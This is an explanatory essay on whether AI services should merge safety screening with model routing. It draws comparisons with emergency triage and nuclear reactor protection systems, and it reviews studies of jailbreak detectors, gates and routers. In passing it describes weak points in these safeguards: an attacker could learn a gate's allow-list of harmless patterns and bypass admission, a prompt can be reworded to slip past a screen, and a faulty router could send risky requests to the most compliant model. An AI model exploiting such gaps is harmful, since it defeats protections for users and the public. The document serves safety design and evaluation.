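# Should AI safety screening and task routing be one decision?

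## Safety gates, task routers and medical triage

Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually run several at once, which differ in ability, speed and price. For each request, the service must decide whether it is too harmful to handle normally and which model should answer it. Engineers often give each decision to its own classifier, a model that reads the text and sorts it into categories. Both classifiers read the same text at about the same time, so an engineer might reasonably ask why two are needed.

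Hospital emergency departments have faced a version of this problem since the late 1990s. A triage nurse sorts arriving patients by judging how much danger each one is in and how much of the department's equipment and staff each will need. In most American hospitals, the nurse then records both judgments as a single number.

### One request, two questions

A nursing student might ask a chatbot how botulinum toxin paralyses a muscle. The answer is in any physiology textbook, so a cheap model could answer it. But a would-be poisoner might ask the same question, so a cautious service would also screen it for safety.

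Suppose the student has picked Claude Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, automated safety classifiers run on every request and cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results. If none of them flags the request, Fable answers. If the biology classifier flags it, the service re-runs the same request on Opus 5, a less capable model, and tells the student about the switch. This is a fallback, used instead of a refusal, and it doesn't depend on how difficult the question is. Toxicology is on the guarded list, though ordinary educational questions should now mostly pass, so either model could end up answering the student's question.

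A task router chooses a model mainly by how difficult the prompt is. Microsoft offers one, a trained model that predicts which language model will perform best on each prompt. Such a router might well send the student's question to a small model because a small model can answer it. So the student could get a weaker model in both services, for unrelated reasons.

A task's difficulty is separate from its potential for harm in other cases too. Reorganising a large computer program is hard but usually harmless, while almost any model could write a threatening letter to a neighbour.

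### What each component predicts

A safety gate decides whether a request is too harmful to handle normally. It estimates the probability that the request falls in a guarded area and treats the request as guarded if the estimate exceeds a set threshold. Its training starts from written rules. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic staff wrote a "constitution" (a set of rules for telling guarded content from permitted content) for the model's biology gate, built training data from it and trained the classifier on that data. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. It then rewrote the rules to permit benign uses and retrained the classifier, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. The correct verdict on a request therefore depends partly on policy, which can change within weeks.

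A task router picks which model answers. Its training data usually come from experience: developers run many past queries through the candidate models and record which answers were right, as *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (2026) describes. From these records the router learns to estimate each model's chance of success on a new query. *Ensemble Routing for Prompt-Adaptive Cost-Aware LLM Inference* (2026) gives a formula for the choice that follows. For each model the router computes

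J = αp + (1 − α)(1 − c)

where p is the estimated probability of a correct answer, c is the cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and α, also between 0 and 1, sets how much the operator cares about quality relative to cost. The model with the highest J gets the request.

In an invented example, a strong model has p = 0.9 and c = 0.8, and a weak one has p = 0.7 and c = 0.1. With α at 0.5, the strong model scores 0.55 and the weak one 0.80, so the weak model answers. With α at 0.9, the scores are 0.83 and 0.72, so the strong model answers. The switch happens at α ≈ 0.78. The formula doesn't include harm, so an operator who wanted to account for it would have to add a term and decide how heavily to weigh harm against correctness.

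Commercial routers draw on messier signals. OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists the router's training signals as users switching models, their preferences between responses, and measured correctness. Many users found the system opaque, and The Decoder reported that by March 2026 automatic switching had become an option in a settings menu. Even so, Microsoft expanded its own router from two cloud regions to 28 in 2026, according to InfoQ's *Foundry Model Router Expands from Two Regions to 28* (2026).

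### Four things that two decisions can share

People who propose "combining" safety screening and task routing may mean different things. The two decisions can share the computation that reads the request, the output label, the action that follows, or the component that engineers maintain. Sharing one of these does not require sharing the rest.

Computation is the easiest thing for safety screening and task routing to share. When a language model processes a request, in what engineers call a forward pass, it produces long lists of internal numbers, and a small add-on can use these to produce a safety verdict. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) presents an add-on of this kind with 35 million trainable parameters, compared with several billion for a separate safety model. The model processes the request only once, but the safety verdict is still a separate output, so engineers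 can give it its own threshold.

Sharing the label goes further because it loses information. *LLM Classifier Routing*, NVIDIA's guide to one of its routing tools, describes a classifier that grades each request as simple, medium, complex or reasoning. The tool then translates the grade into "weak" or "strong", the two models on offer. Under the settings for personal-assistant software, high-risk external actions can also move a request up to the strong model, so anyone who later sees "strong" in a log cannot tell from that word whether the request was difficult or risky. Anthropic, by contrast, sends its risky requests to a weaker model. "Risk" in NVIDIA's tool seems to mean that a mistake would have serious consequences, whereas Anthropic is worried about a user who should not get expert help at all, so the two kinds of risk call for opposite responses.

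The Fable fallback responds to a harm verdict by switching models, which is also what a task router does. But a harm verdict does not always lead to a switch. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the same verdict pauses the conversation instead, and Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning without falling back to another model.

Finally, one piece of software can produce both verdicts. In *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026), one classifier checks for jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model out of its safeguards), another checks for personal information, and others identify what the user wants. They all run at the same time, so the wait is only as long as the slowest one takes. A single decision engine can combine their results in its rules, for instance by applying strict jailbreak detection only to financial queries. When a safety rule fires, the software replies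 immediately without contacting a model. The safety and routing verdicts remain separate, but engineers have only one system to update, and a failure in it can affect both.

### Three designs

This section compares three designs. In the one-step design, a single classifier output determines both whether a request is harmful and which model handles it. In the gate-first design, a separate safety gate checks the request for harm before any task router acts. In the two-verdict design, harm and model choice have separate outputs and thresholds but share computation or the action that follows.

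| What the decisions share | One-step | Gate-first | Two-verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Yes | Usually not | Often |
| Output label | Yes | No | No |
| Action | Yes | No: the gate stops a request or passes it on | Often, as in a fallback |
| Maintained component | Yes | Sometimes | Often |

*SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) clearly states the gate-first position. Its system for small language models decides whether to admit a request, then selects a handling policy only for those it admits. This "routing" step chooses instructions for a single model rather than choosing among models. Routing software can also include such a gate. *The Workload-Router-Pool Architecture for LLM Inference Optimization* (2026), from the vLLM Semantic Router project, puts a safe-or-unsafe check before routing. Only flagged requests go to a second classifier, which assigns one of nine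 hazard categories. The operator can then block a privacy violation and send a query involving misinformation to a model grounded in facts.

NVIDIA's tool comes close to the one-step design, though its label only chooses between two models and has no option to refuse. Fable is a mixed case. The user, not a task router, normally chooses the model, and separate classifiers check for harm. But a flag usually leads to a change of model, so Fable fits the two-verdict definition better than the gate-first one.

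### Triage and the Emergency Severity Index

The Emergency Severity Index (ESI), conceived by the physicians Richard Wuerz and David Eitel in 1998, is the triage scale that most resembles these designs. It has five levels, from 1 (most urgent) to 5. It counts the resources a patient is expected to need and sets no waiting times. Some other scales, such as the Canadian and Australasian ones, tie each level to how long a patient can wait. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), the official guide, reports that 94% of US emergency departments use the ESI. This fifth edition is still current, as the association's *List of updates to ESI Handbook* (2025) records only small corrections to wording and symbols.

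The nurse works through four decision points in a fixed order.

- **A. Does the patient need an immediate lifesaving intervention?** Examples are a breathing tube, defibrillation or an emergency drug such as epinephrine. Diagnostic tests do not count, so an urgent brain scan for a stroke is not enough. A yes means level 1.
- **B. Is this a high-risk situation?** The nurse looks for a patient who could easily deteriorate, who is newly confused or lethargic, or who is in severe pain or distress. Chest pain that suggests a heart attack qualifies, as does fever in a chemotherapy patient. A pain score of 7 out of 10 prompts the nurse to consider level 2 but does not settle it, because someone with an uncomplicated limb injury can wait with ice and painkillers. A yes means level 2.
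- **C. How many resources will the patient need?** The nurse predicts how many different kinds of resource staff will use before they can discharge, admit or transfer the patient. Two blood tests count as one resource, and a blood test plus a chest X-ray as two. Oral medicines and prescriptions count as none. Two or more resources mean level 3, one means level 4, and none means level 5.
- **D. Are the vital signs high-risk?** For an adult the warning lines are a heart rate above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute, or blood oxygen below 92%. Crossing one sends the nurse back to reconsider the level. It does not raise the level automatically.

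Two patients from the handbook show how much judgment point D leaves to the nurse. A 34-year-old with abdominal pain and vomiting stays at level 3 because her vital signs are normal except for a heart rate of 102. A 28-year-old, also with abdominal pain, last had a period eight weeks ago. Her heart rate is 120 and her blood pressure is low, so the nurse moves her from level 3 to level 2 because she may be bleeding internally from an ectopic pregnancy. An alert nurse might have assigned level 2 at point B, where possible ectopic pregnancy is a listed example, but point D exists partly to catch cases missed there.

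Staff using the ESI assess danger first, as in a gate-first system, but record danger and resources on one five-level scale, as in a one-step system. Levels 1 and 2 depend only on danger, while the choice among levels 3 to 5 depends mostly on the number of tests and treatments. A level 2 rating therefore doesn't show how many resources a patient will use, and even some level 1 patients, such as those with low blood sugar, may go home after treatment.

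The order of questions does not fully protect the danger judgment either. The Emergency Nurses Association writes that nurses in crowded departments had tended to set the level by available beds rather than by the patient's condition, and that language was removed from point B in the fifth edition to discourage this. The association also warns of colleagues who press nurses to downgrade patients when the department is full.

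The comparison with AI services has limits. Patients in danger get faster and more intensive care, while AI services send flagged requests to a weaker model or refuse them. Also, few patients try to look healthier than they are, whereas Anthropic expects sophisticated attackers to disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

### Counting the errors

Four counts describe how well any yes-or-no check performs. Zhou and colleagues tested their system on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, with its checks on both incoming requests and outgoing answers switched on. Their percentages translate into these counts:

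| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 176 | 24 | 200 |
| Harmless | 21 | 179 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of harmful requests that the system catches, here 176 of 200, or 88%. The other 24 are missed harm. Specificity is the share of harmless requests that it leaves alone, here 179 of 200, or 89.5%. The other 21 are false alarms. Lowering a gate's threshold moves requests from the right-hand column to the left in both rows, which raises sensitivity and lowers specificity.

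Neither percentage depends on how common harmful requests are, but the number of false alarms does. If only 100 requests in 100,000 were harmful, a system with these rates would catch 88 of them and block about 10,500 harmless ones.

In triage, missed harm corresponds to undertriage, giving a patient a less urgent level than the case warrants, and a false alarm corresponds to overtriage, giving a more urgent one. The match is exact only if the scale is reduced to two categories, split between levels 2 and 3. *Evaluation of the Emergency Severity Index in US Emergency Departments* (2023), a study of 21 Californian departments, uses that split to measure sensitivity, the share of patients who turned out to need a life-stabilizing intervention and had received level 1 or 2. Undertriage is broader, since it can include a patient at level 5 who belonged at level 4 and was never in danger. The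 undertriage rate is also a share of all visits, not just those of patients who needed such an intervention, so the study can report undertriage in 3.3% of visits alongside a sensitivity of only 65.9%. Neither figure measures whether two nurses would give the same patient the same level. Researchers measure that with kappa, which is agreement beyond chance.

Triage researchers have an advantage over people who test safety gates because they can look up what happened to the patient afterwards. A company that blocks a request seldom learns what the user would have done with the answer, so its counts of missed harm and false alarms depend on someone's prior judgment of which requests were harmful.

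## The case for deciding both in one step

The arguments for a one-step design are scattered across engineering papers and company announcements. Put together, they make a case with four premises:

1. Both questions are about the same text, so whatever a classifier learns in order to pick a model should also help it judge harm.
2. One pass over the text is faster and cheaper than two.
3. One output cannot contradict itself, whereas two classifiers can give answers that don't fit together.
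4. Some requests need a different model because they are risky, so for them choosing a model *is* the safety decision.

If all four premises hold, a service should train one classifier to choose where each request goes, with refusal as one of the options. The last premise matters most because it would mean that harm and model choice are not really separate questions, while the other three make the one-step design convenient.

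### One text, one classifier

*Guarded Query Routing for Large Language Models* (Šléher, Brach and colleagues, 2025) makes the argument from shared text most clearly. It studies routers for a service with three specialist models, for law, finance and healthcare. A standard classifier divides all its confidence among the options it has, so it will assign a question about football to one of the three, perhaps very confidently. A router therefore needs a "none of these" option even if safety is not a concern. That option can also catch abusive requests, so the operator does not have to pay for a separate safety model.

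Their best small classifier, WideMLP, scores each domain separately and rejects a request if no score reaches a threshold. They trained it only on legal, financial and medical questions, then tested it on 9,000 new ones and on seven collections that it should reject. Five contain toxic or offensive text, and two contain ordinary questions about machine learning and general knowledge. With the threshold at 0.99, WideMLP sent 84% of the in-domain questions to the right domain and rejected an average of 91% of each of the seven collections.

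WideMLP is a true one-step design and works fairly well, but its reject option detects unfamiliar questions rather than harmful ones. It rejected 94% of the machine-learning questions, while the larger version of Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety model, let all of them through. The questions are harmless, but the benchmark counts rejecting them as a success and letting them through as a failure.

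The opposite error is probably worse. The benchmark's unsafe text comes from toxic comments and hate speech, which look nothing like medical questions. The nursing student's and the would-be poisoner's questions about botulinum toxin both look like medical questions, so WideMLP would presumably send both to the healthcare model.

The single threshold also controls both screening and routing. When Šléher and colleagues raised it from 0.75 to 0.99, average rejection rose from 73% to 91%, but correct routing fell from 94% to 84%, or about 830 fewer of the 9,000 in-domain questions. An operator who wants to be stricter about abuse has to turn away more people with ordinary legal and medical questions.

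Screening and routing can use the same text and still give separate answers, just as a laboratory can measure blood sugar and cholesterol from one blood sample and report two numbers. Even a single label could keep both answers if it had a separate value for every combination of harm and model choice.

### Counting reasoning steps

A more ambitious idea is to use one quantity to detect both difficulty and bad intent. In *Harnessing Chain-of-Thought Metadata for Task Routing and Adversarial Prompt Detection*, Marinelli, Pichlmeier and Bisztray (2025) proposed using the number of steps a reasoning model takes to solve a problem. Harder problems should take more steps, and an unusual number might indicate an adversarial prompt, one written to make a model ignore its instructions or safeguards.

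They took 100 problems from MathInstruct, a collection of mathematics questions, and had a small DeepSeek model solve each one in numbered steps. They then trained a random forest (a group of decision trees whose predictions are averaged) to predict the number of steps from the words of the problem, so that a service would not have to run the reasoning model first. Prompts above a certain predicted count went to a larger model, so routing needed no further classifier. To detect adversarial prompts, they added the predicted count to the prompts in two labelled datasets and trained a new random forest on each.

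The study uses a two-verdict design rather than training one classifier for both screening and routing. One model predicts a number that both jobs use, and separate classifiers detect adversarial prompts.

The best-known figure from the study is 95% accuracy at detecting adversarial prompts. The rates it reports imply these counts:

| Test set | Adversarial prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Accuracy | Accuracy if every prompt is called harmless |
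|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIA | 18 of 30 | 2 of 270 | 95% | 90% |
| deepset | 18 of 41 | 6 of 69 | 74% | 63% |

The classifiers do better than chance, but they miss 40% of the adversarial prompts in one dataset and more than half in the other.

The routing results are also weaker than they look. With a threshold of about 35 steps, the average response took 6.5 seconds, 25% less than the 8.7-second average of the three available models. But the smallest model alone also took 6.5 seconds, and its answers matched the reference answers equally well, so the router had apparently sent almost everything to that model.

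The predicted count is also a poor measure of difficulty. On DIA, where experts had graded the questions by difficulty, it averaged 7.6 steps for easy questions, 7.5 for medium ones and 8.1 for hard ones. Marinelli and colleagues tried two sets of thresholds, and under either set, prompts with these counts would all go to the same model. This signal doesn't work very well for screening or routing, though a better one might work for both.

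### Speed and cost

If a safety check takes 40 milliseconds and a router takes 5, running one after the other takes 45. A combined classifier saves time only if it takes less than 45 milliseconds, and it has to be accurate enough for the harder of the two decisions. If judging harm needs a large model, the combined classifier will probably need to be large as well.

Šléher and colleagues report that WideMLP took under 4 milliseconds per request, against 63 for a language model on the same machine and 667 for one they reached over the internet. But this compares a small classifier with large ones. Running two WideMLPs in sequence, one for each question, would take about 7 milliseconds, still far less than either language model. Llama Guard 3 took 42 to 83 milliseconds, which a user waiting several seconds for an answer would hardly notice.

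Running checks in parallel doesn't save any computation, though, so saving computation is a stronger argument for a single step than saving time. A safety model with billions of parameters uses a lot of computation if it has to process every request. The add-on in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* avoids most of this by reusing the answering model's computation, and it still gives a separate safety verdict. However, a model must start processing the request before the add-on can classify it. If the verdict then sends the request to a different model, the first model's work is wasted.

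Some evidence suggests that a useful signal appears early in that computation. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tried to predict whether each of four reasoning models would refuse a request. A simple classifier that used a model's internal numbers at the first word of its reasoning was right 76% to 88% of the time, with refusals and answers weighted equally. However, the classifier predicted whether the model would refuse, not whether the request was harmful.

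### Contradictory verdicts

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Free Policy Languages for Probabilistic ML Predicates*, give an example of how separate classifiers can clash. In their routing software, each classifier scores the question, and the software checks its rules in order of priority. When a user asks about the probability of quantum tunnelling, the science classifier scores the question at 0.89 and the mathematics classifier at 0.52, both above the threshold of 0.5. Because the mathematics rule has higher priority, the software sends this physics question to a mathematics model without warning the engineer.

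Their remedy is to compare the scores with each other. For each score s, the software computes a share

share = exp(s/τ) ÷ (sum of exp(s/τ) over all the classifiers in the group)

where τ, the temperature, controls how strongly the highest score dominates. The shares add up to 1, so only one of them can exceed one half. With τ at 0.1 and a third classifier scoring 0.31, science gets a share of about 97% and mathematics about 2%. (The paper prints 72% and 24%, which do not follow from its formula, but science wins either way.)

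This works because the engineer wants to select only one subject. But a question can belong to a subject and also be harmful. Suppose someone added a harm classifier to the group, and a dangerous chemistry question scored 0.85 for chemistry and 0.80 for harm. Chemistry would get 62% and harm 38%, so only the chemistry rule would apply. The combined output would be consistent, but the service would miss the harm, even though the harm score on its own would have easily passed the threshold.

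Liu and colleagues avoid this in their sample policies, which check for jailbreaks first and make only the subjects compete. A fixed order like this also keeps the service from taking contradictory actions. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents another way to prevent contradictions, using a safety classifier that performs several moderation tasks together and gives each its own output. If the classifier detects a jailbreak, it marks the prompt as unsafe, even if its general safety output was "safe".

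Such rules ignore how confident each classifier is, which caused the trouble with the physics question. But operators often want rules about harm to work this way. Similarly, a patient in cardiac arrest is ESI level 1 no matter how few tests the nurse expects to order.

### OpenAI's distress routing

The best real example of switching models for safety reasons comes from ChatGPT's router, which OpenAI built to choose between fast and reasoning models. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of the company's models, lists the router's criteria as the type of conversation, its expected complexity, the need for tools, and any intent the user stated, but does not include harm among them.

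On 2 September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that the router would soon also send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5 Thinking, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI's reason was that, in its tests, reasoning models "more consistently follow and apply safety guidelines" and better resist adversarial prompts.

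By the end of the month OpenAI was testing the system. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, called it "similar to how we route conversations that require extra thinking" in a statement reproduced on a programmer's blog (Willison, 2025). By then the trigger had widened to "sensitive and emotional topics", and each switch was temporary. Turley's comparison sums up the argument for one step, which is that the service can respond to difficult and delicate messages in the same way because either kind may need a different model.

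OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an update on 3 October to GPT-5 Instant, the fast model, which the company said now handled messages from users in distress as well as GPT-5 Thinking did. If these users had selected automatic mode or a non-reasoning model, OpenAI would now route them to GPT-5 Instant because it answered more quickly. On a deliberately hard mental-health test in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the share of answers without disallowed content rose from 27% for the August version of Instant to 93% for the October version.

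So hard questions and messages from people in distress belonged with the same kind of model for only a few weeks. After 3 October, a hard physics problem still belonged with a reasoning model, but a message from someone in distress belonged with the fast one. If the router's only output had been "needs reasoning", OpenAI could not have redirected one group without the other, so some part of the system must have distinguished between them.

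That could have been an extra value on one classifier's label or a second classifier, and OpenAI has not published which. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) mentions classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time, but does not connect them to the router. The Decoder reported that users had found what looked like another destination, used for requests that might be illegal. Either arrangement could explain this.

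Users also found that the system often switched models on harmless emotional or personal messages. Some of this was to be expected, because the messages it needs to catch are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages, or 5 in 10,000, contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and says that detecting enough of them means tolerating some false alarms. A detector that wrongly flagged just 1% of the other messages would switch models on about 100 harmless ones to catch those 5. Difficult questions are presumably much more common, so there is no particular reason to expect a threshold that works for difficulty to work for distress.

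### Are reasoning models safer?

Tests on open-weight models, which anyone can download, have given little support to OpenAI's reason for choosing reasoning models. Ri and colleagues compared answers with reasoning switched on and off, using 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones. With reasoning on, none of the four models got better at both refusing the harmful prompts and answering the harmless ones. Three became more willing to answer both kinds, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B became less willing to answer either kind.

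Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, found that reasoning raised the share of unsafe answers at all four sizes of Qwen3 they tested. The share rose from 31.7% to 40.8% at 1.7 billion parameters, but only from 18.3% to 20.0% at 8 billion. *SafeRBench* (2025), however, reports that reasoning made mid-sized models in the same family safer and the smallest and largest ones riskier.

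These studies mostly concern small models and harmful requests, so they don't refute OpenAI's claim about how its own models treat people in distress. But they suggest that any advantage comes from how a company trains a model on its safety rules, not from reasoning itself. The October update also supports this, because GPT-5 Instant caught up through training and remained a fast model.

*False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) examines how much a service gains by choosing models according to risk, using published results for 44 models on 393 harmful test requests. Bhatti and Vaddina trained a router to pick the model least likely to respond harmfully, then tested it on categories of request left out of its training. They compared it with the simple policy of using one model for everything, whichever had been safest on the training categories.

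The router lowered the average rate of harmful answers from 23.0% to 22.3% when it had two models to choose from, and from 11.3% to 8.2% when it had all 44. The median difference was zero because in most comparisons the router picked the same model as the simple policy.

However, the model with the lowest harm rate refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model. This is a decent reason to use a cautious model only for risky requests and let other models answer the rest. But the service then has to work out which requests are risky before it can choose a model, which is what a safety gate does.

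## The case for a separate safety gate

The gate-first design screens for harm as a separate step before choosing a model, much as triage nurses check whether a patient is in danger before estimating how many tests they will need. The argument for it is that a wrong verdict on harm usually does far more damage than a wrong choice of model. The two decisions can also be made at different times, and different people are responsible for them. Finally, the safety check should keep working if the task router breaks.

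These arguments could hold even if one classifier could learn both jobs perfectly. Some researchers also argue that it would learn them badly, because training for one task interferes with learning another. Some evidence supports this, but it comes from classifiers that judge several kinds of harm, rather than harm and difficulty.

### Costs and owners

If a task router sends a hard tax question to a weak model, the user gets a poor answer and may have to ask again. If the router sends an easy question to an expensive model, the company wastes a little money. But if a safety gate lets through a request for help with a nerve agent and a model answers it, the company can't take the answer back.

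In *Multi-Tier Edge Triage*, Broyde and Joshi (2026) describe two ways in which safety screening for medical assistants differs from ordinary model routing. First, a missed violation is worse than a false alarm, because it can hurt a patient or break the law, while a false alarm mostly gets in a clinician's way. Second, the screen has to run in milliseconds on the server that already handles the request. Because missed violations are worse, an operator will want to set the threshold for harm without changing the one for model choice. This requires two outputs, though not necessarily two classifiers.

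The assistant that Broyde and Joshi invented for their tests shows how safety rules and routing can have different owners. It writes to patients, and it must not reveal identifying health information, diagnose or prescribe, use language above a fifth-grade reading level, or go along with insults to the clinic. The first rule comes from privacy law, the second from limits on who may practise medicine, and the last presumably from the marketing department. The people who care about these rules don't need to know which model is cheapest. The engineers who do will adjust the task router whenever prices change, and they should not be able to loosen a privacy rule by accident in the process.

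Separate decisions also leave a clearer record. For every decision, including approvals, Zhou and colleagues' system logs the stage that made it, the rule applied, the evidence consulted and the outcome. The system mishandled 102 of 600 cases in a stress test, and a reviewer could use the log to find the stage where each mistake first appeared. They did not test whether human auditors would find the log useful. A combined classifier could keep a similar log only if it gave two outputs.

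### What a service can decide, and when

SAFESHIELD is a system for small language models that people run on their own hardware. It divides the handling of a request into four decisions.

| Decision | Question | When the system can decide | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | May this request enter the system? | On arrival | Admit or reject |
| Routing | Which handling policy applies? | After admission, before the model starts writing | A policy |
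| Evidence | Is there enough source material to support an answer? | Before the model starts writing, if the request needs sources | Grounded or ungrounded |
| Release | May the user see this response? | After the model has written it | Release or block |

At admission, the software first compares the request with a list of harmless patterns and admits it immediately if one matches. Otherwise, it applies rules for known harmful requests and runs Llama Prompt Guard 2, Meta's detector for jailbreaks and similar tricks. If either check flags the request, the software blocks it. An attacker who worked out the harmless patterns could presumably bypass this gate, leaving only the later checks.

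Timing is a very strong argument for a separate check before a response is released. A classifier that reads only the request can't judge a response that doesn't exist yet, and a harmless-looking request may still produce a harmful response. A design that screens and routes in one step can therefore replace the check on requests, but checking responses requires another component.

Timing is a much weaker reason to separate admission from model choice, because both depend only on the request and a service could make both decisions at the same time. Zhou and colleagues put routing after admission so that a rejection ends the process, not because routing needs information that only admission can supply.

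Their routing stage also does some safety work. A request that suggests a risk of self-harm can pass admission, and the routing stage then gives the model an instruction about the risk. This is sensible, because refusing to talk to a suicidal person would be a bad response. But it means even a gate-first system may leave some of the most delicate messages to a later stage, as OpenAI did with its distress routing.

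### Recording a rejection without enforcing it

Zhou and colleagues tested how much the gate's power to stop a request matters. They used the same 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts as in their main filtering test, and switched off two of the later checks, which look for unstable or unsupported answers. In one condition, a rejection at admission ended the process. In the other, the software recorded the same rejection but kept processing the request.

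| | Rejections enforced | Rejections only recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts stopped | 163 of 200 (81.5%) | 108 of 200 (54.0%) |
| Harmless prompts refused | 20 of 200 (10.0%) | 19 of 200 (9.5%) |

Enforcement stopped 55 more harmful prompts but raised one more false alarm. The two conditions differed in correctness on 70 prompts, and the enforced version was right on 62 of them, which is very unlikely to be luck.

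This shows that a gate must be able to stop a request. It does not compare a separate gate with a combined classifier, because both conditions used the same separate gate. A one-step classifier with a "refuse" option would presumably do worse too if an engineer ignored its refusals.

The size of the drop is also a bit puzzling. In the main filtering test, the underlying model with no added safeguards refused 69% of the harmful prompts, more than the 54% the whole system stopped when it did not act on its own rejections. The two tests probably differ in what counts as a stopped request, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

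Another test removed whole stages of the system. On 400 harmful prompts from HarmBench, a standard collection, the complete system gave one unsafe response. It gave 27 without the admission check and 66 without either the admission or the release check. Removing only the release check made no difference, though these prompts are openly harmful and so leave little for a release check to catch. This supports having some admission check, but again, that check could be part of a combined classifier.

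A gate saves time when it rejects a request, because the request never reaches the model. In the same test, where every prompt was harmful, the average request took 297 milliseconds with the full system and 4,008 without the admission check. In ordinary traffic, nearly all requests are harmless, so the gate would seldom save time and would add its own running time to almost every request.

### Protection and control in nuclear reactors

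Nuclear engineers have argued for more than half a century about a similar separation, between a reactor's control systems and its protection system. The control systems keep quantities such as power and temperature within their normal ranges, while the protection system detects an accident and starts the equipment that shuts the reactor down or cools it. Both need measurements from the core, so sharing sensors and electronics is tempting.

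According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), asked reactor manufacturers in early 1969 to examine their designs for failures with a common cause. The AEC issued the final version of its General Design Criteria for nuclear plants in 1971. A later NRC guide, *Criteria for Safety Systems* (1996), applies those criteria to the power, instrumentation and control parts of a plant's safety systems.

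Criterion 24, as given in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, covers the separation of protection and control systems. If any single part of the control system fails, or if any single protection part that both systems use fails or is removed from service, what remains must still meet every requirement for reliability, redundancy and independence. Under the same criterion, "interconnection of the protection and control systems shall be limited" so that it does not significantly impair safety.

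So the rule allows the two systems to share a temperature sensor, as long as the protection system would still have enough other sensors if that one failed. A one-step classifier with nothing behind it does badly by this standard, because when it fails the service loses both its safety check and its task router. A service that shared some computation between the two decisions could still pass if it had an independent check further on. A gate-first service could fail if, for instance, its gate and its task router both depended on one text encoder (the component that turns text into numbers) and there was no other check.

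The neighbouring criteria fill in what separation is for:

- Criterion 22 calls for parts that work on different principles, as far as is practical, so that one cause is less likely to disable them all.
- Criterion 23 requires the protection system to fail into a safe state, or another acceptable one, if it loses power or someone disconnects it. For an AI service, that might mean refusing requests, or sending them to a less capable model, whenever the safety classifier does not respond.
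- Criterion 25 requires the protection system to keep the fuel within its limits even when a control system malfunctions, for example by accidentally withdrawing the rods that hold back the nuclear reaction.

Criterion 25 shows why separation matters so much in a reactor, where a control fault can itself cause the accident. The parallel with AI is weaker here because most faults in a task router would only waste money or produce worse answers, though a faulty router could also send risky requests to whichever model is most willing to answer them.

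The NRC warns that sharing networks, controllers, power supplies or display stations can make digital systems less independent, even when they look separate in the design. AI services also share a lot of equipment of this kind, so a diagram that shows the safety gate and the task router as two boxes is weak evidence that they are independent.

Redundant parts can also fail together in ways that separate hardware can't prevent. The design criteria list "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" among the matters not yet fully worked out. In AI, the obvious example is two classifiers that miss the same disguised requests, even on different servers, because they learned from the same data.

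The precedent has other limits. A reactor's protection system measures physical quantities, which can't be reworded to get past a sensor the way a prompt can be reworded to get past a safety screen. The rules may also change. According to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, a presidential order of May 2025 gave the agency 18 months to finish revising its regulations. In an NRC statement, its chairman, Ho Nieh, said that one proposed rule "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". Still, Criterion 24 is a more useful test than asking whether two components are separate, because an engineer can apply it to any of the three designs by removing one part and checking what still works.

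### A fast check with a slow one behind it

One objection to a separate gate is that it adds time and cost to every request. Broyde and Joshi of Google Cloud studied how small a good gate could be. Many medical assistants send each message over the internet to a large language model to check whether the message breaks a rule. Broyde and Joshi instead propose running a small classifier on the server where the assistant already runs, and using the large model only for doubtful cases.

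The small classifier estimates the probability p that a text breaks a rule. The operator then sets two thresholds:

- If p is below the lower threshold, the system allows the text.
- If p is at or above the upper threshold, the system blocks it.
- If p falls in between, the large model decides.

The main test used 1,000 texts for the invented patient assistant, and half of the texts broke one of its four rules. The small classifier, with 335 million parameters, took 39 milliseconds per check and was right 98.9% of the time. The large model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, took 569 milliseconds and was right 99.2% of the time. The classifier's 11 errors and the large model's 8 were all on different texts, and the difference in accuracy is too small to mean much.

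Broyde and Joshi then used the stored predictions to simulate several ways of combining the two.

| Arrangement | Violations missed, of 500 | False alarms, of 500 | Texts sent to the large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier alone | 9 | 2 | None |
| Large model alone | 7 | 1 | All |
| One threshold at 0.5 | 16 | 0 | 49.3% |
| Two thresholds, 0.2 and 0.8 | 3 | 0 | 1.9% |
| Two thresholds, 0.1 and 0.9 | 3 | 0 | 3.1% |
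| Two thresholds, 0.05 and 0.95 | 6 | 0 | 6.2% |

The single-threshold version allows every text that scores below 0.5 and sends the rest to the large model for a final decision. It missed more violations than either model alone because it blocks a text only when both models flag it. It missed 16 in all, the 9 that the small classifier missed and the 7 that the large model missed.

With two thresholds, the small classifier's high-confidence flags are final, and only uncertain cases go to the large model. This cut the misses to 3. Widening the uncertain range to 0.05–0.95 raised them again, to 6, because the large model could then overturn more of the small classifier's correct flags.

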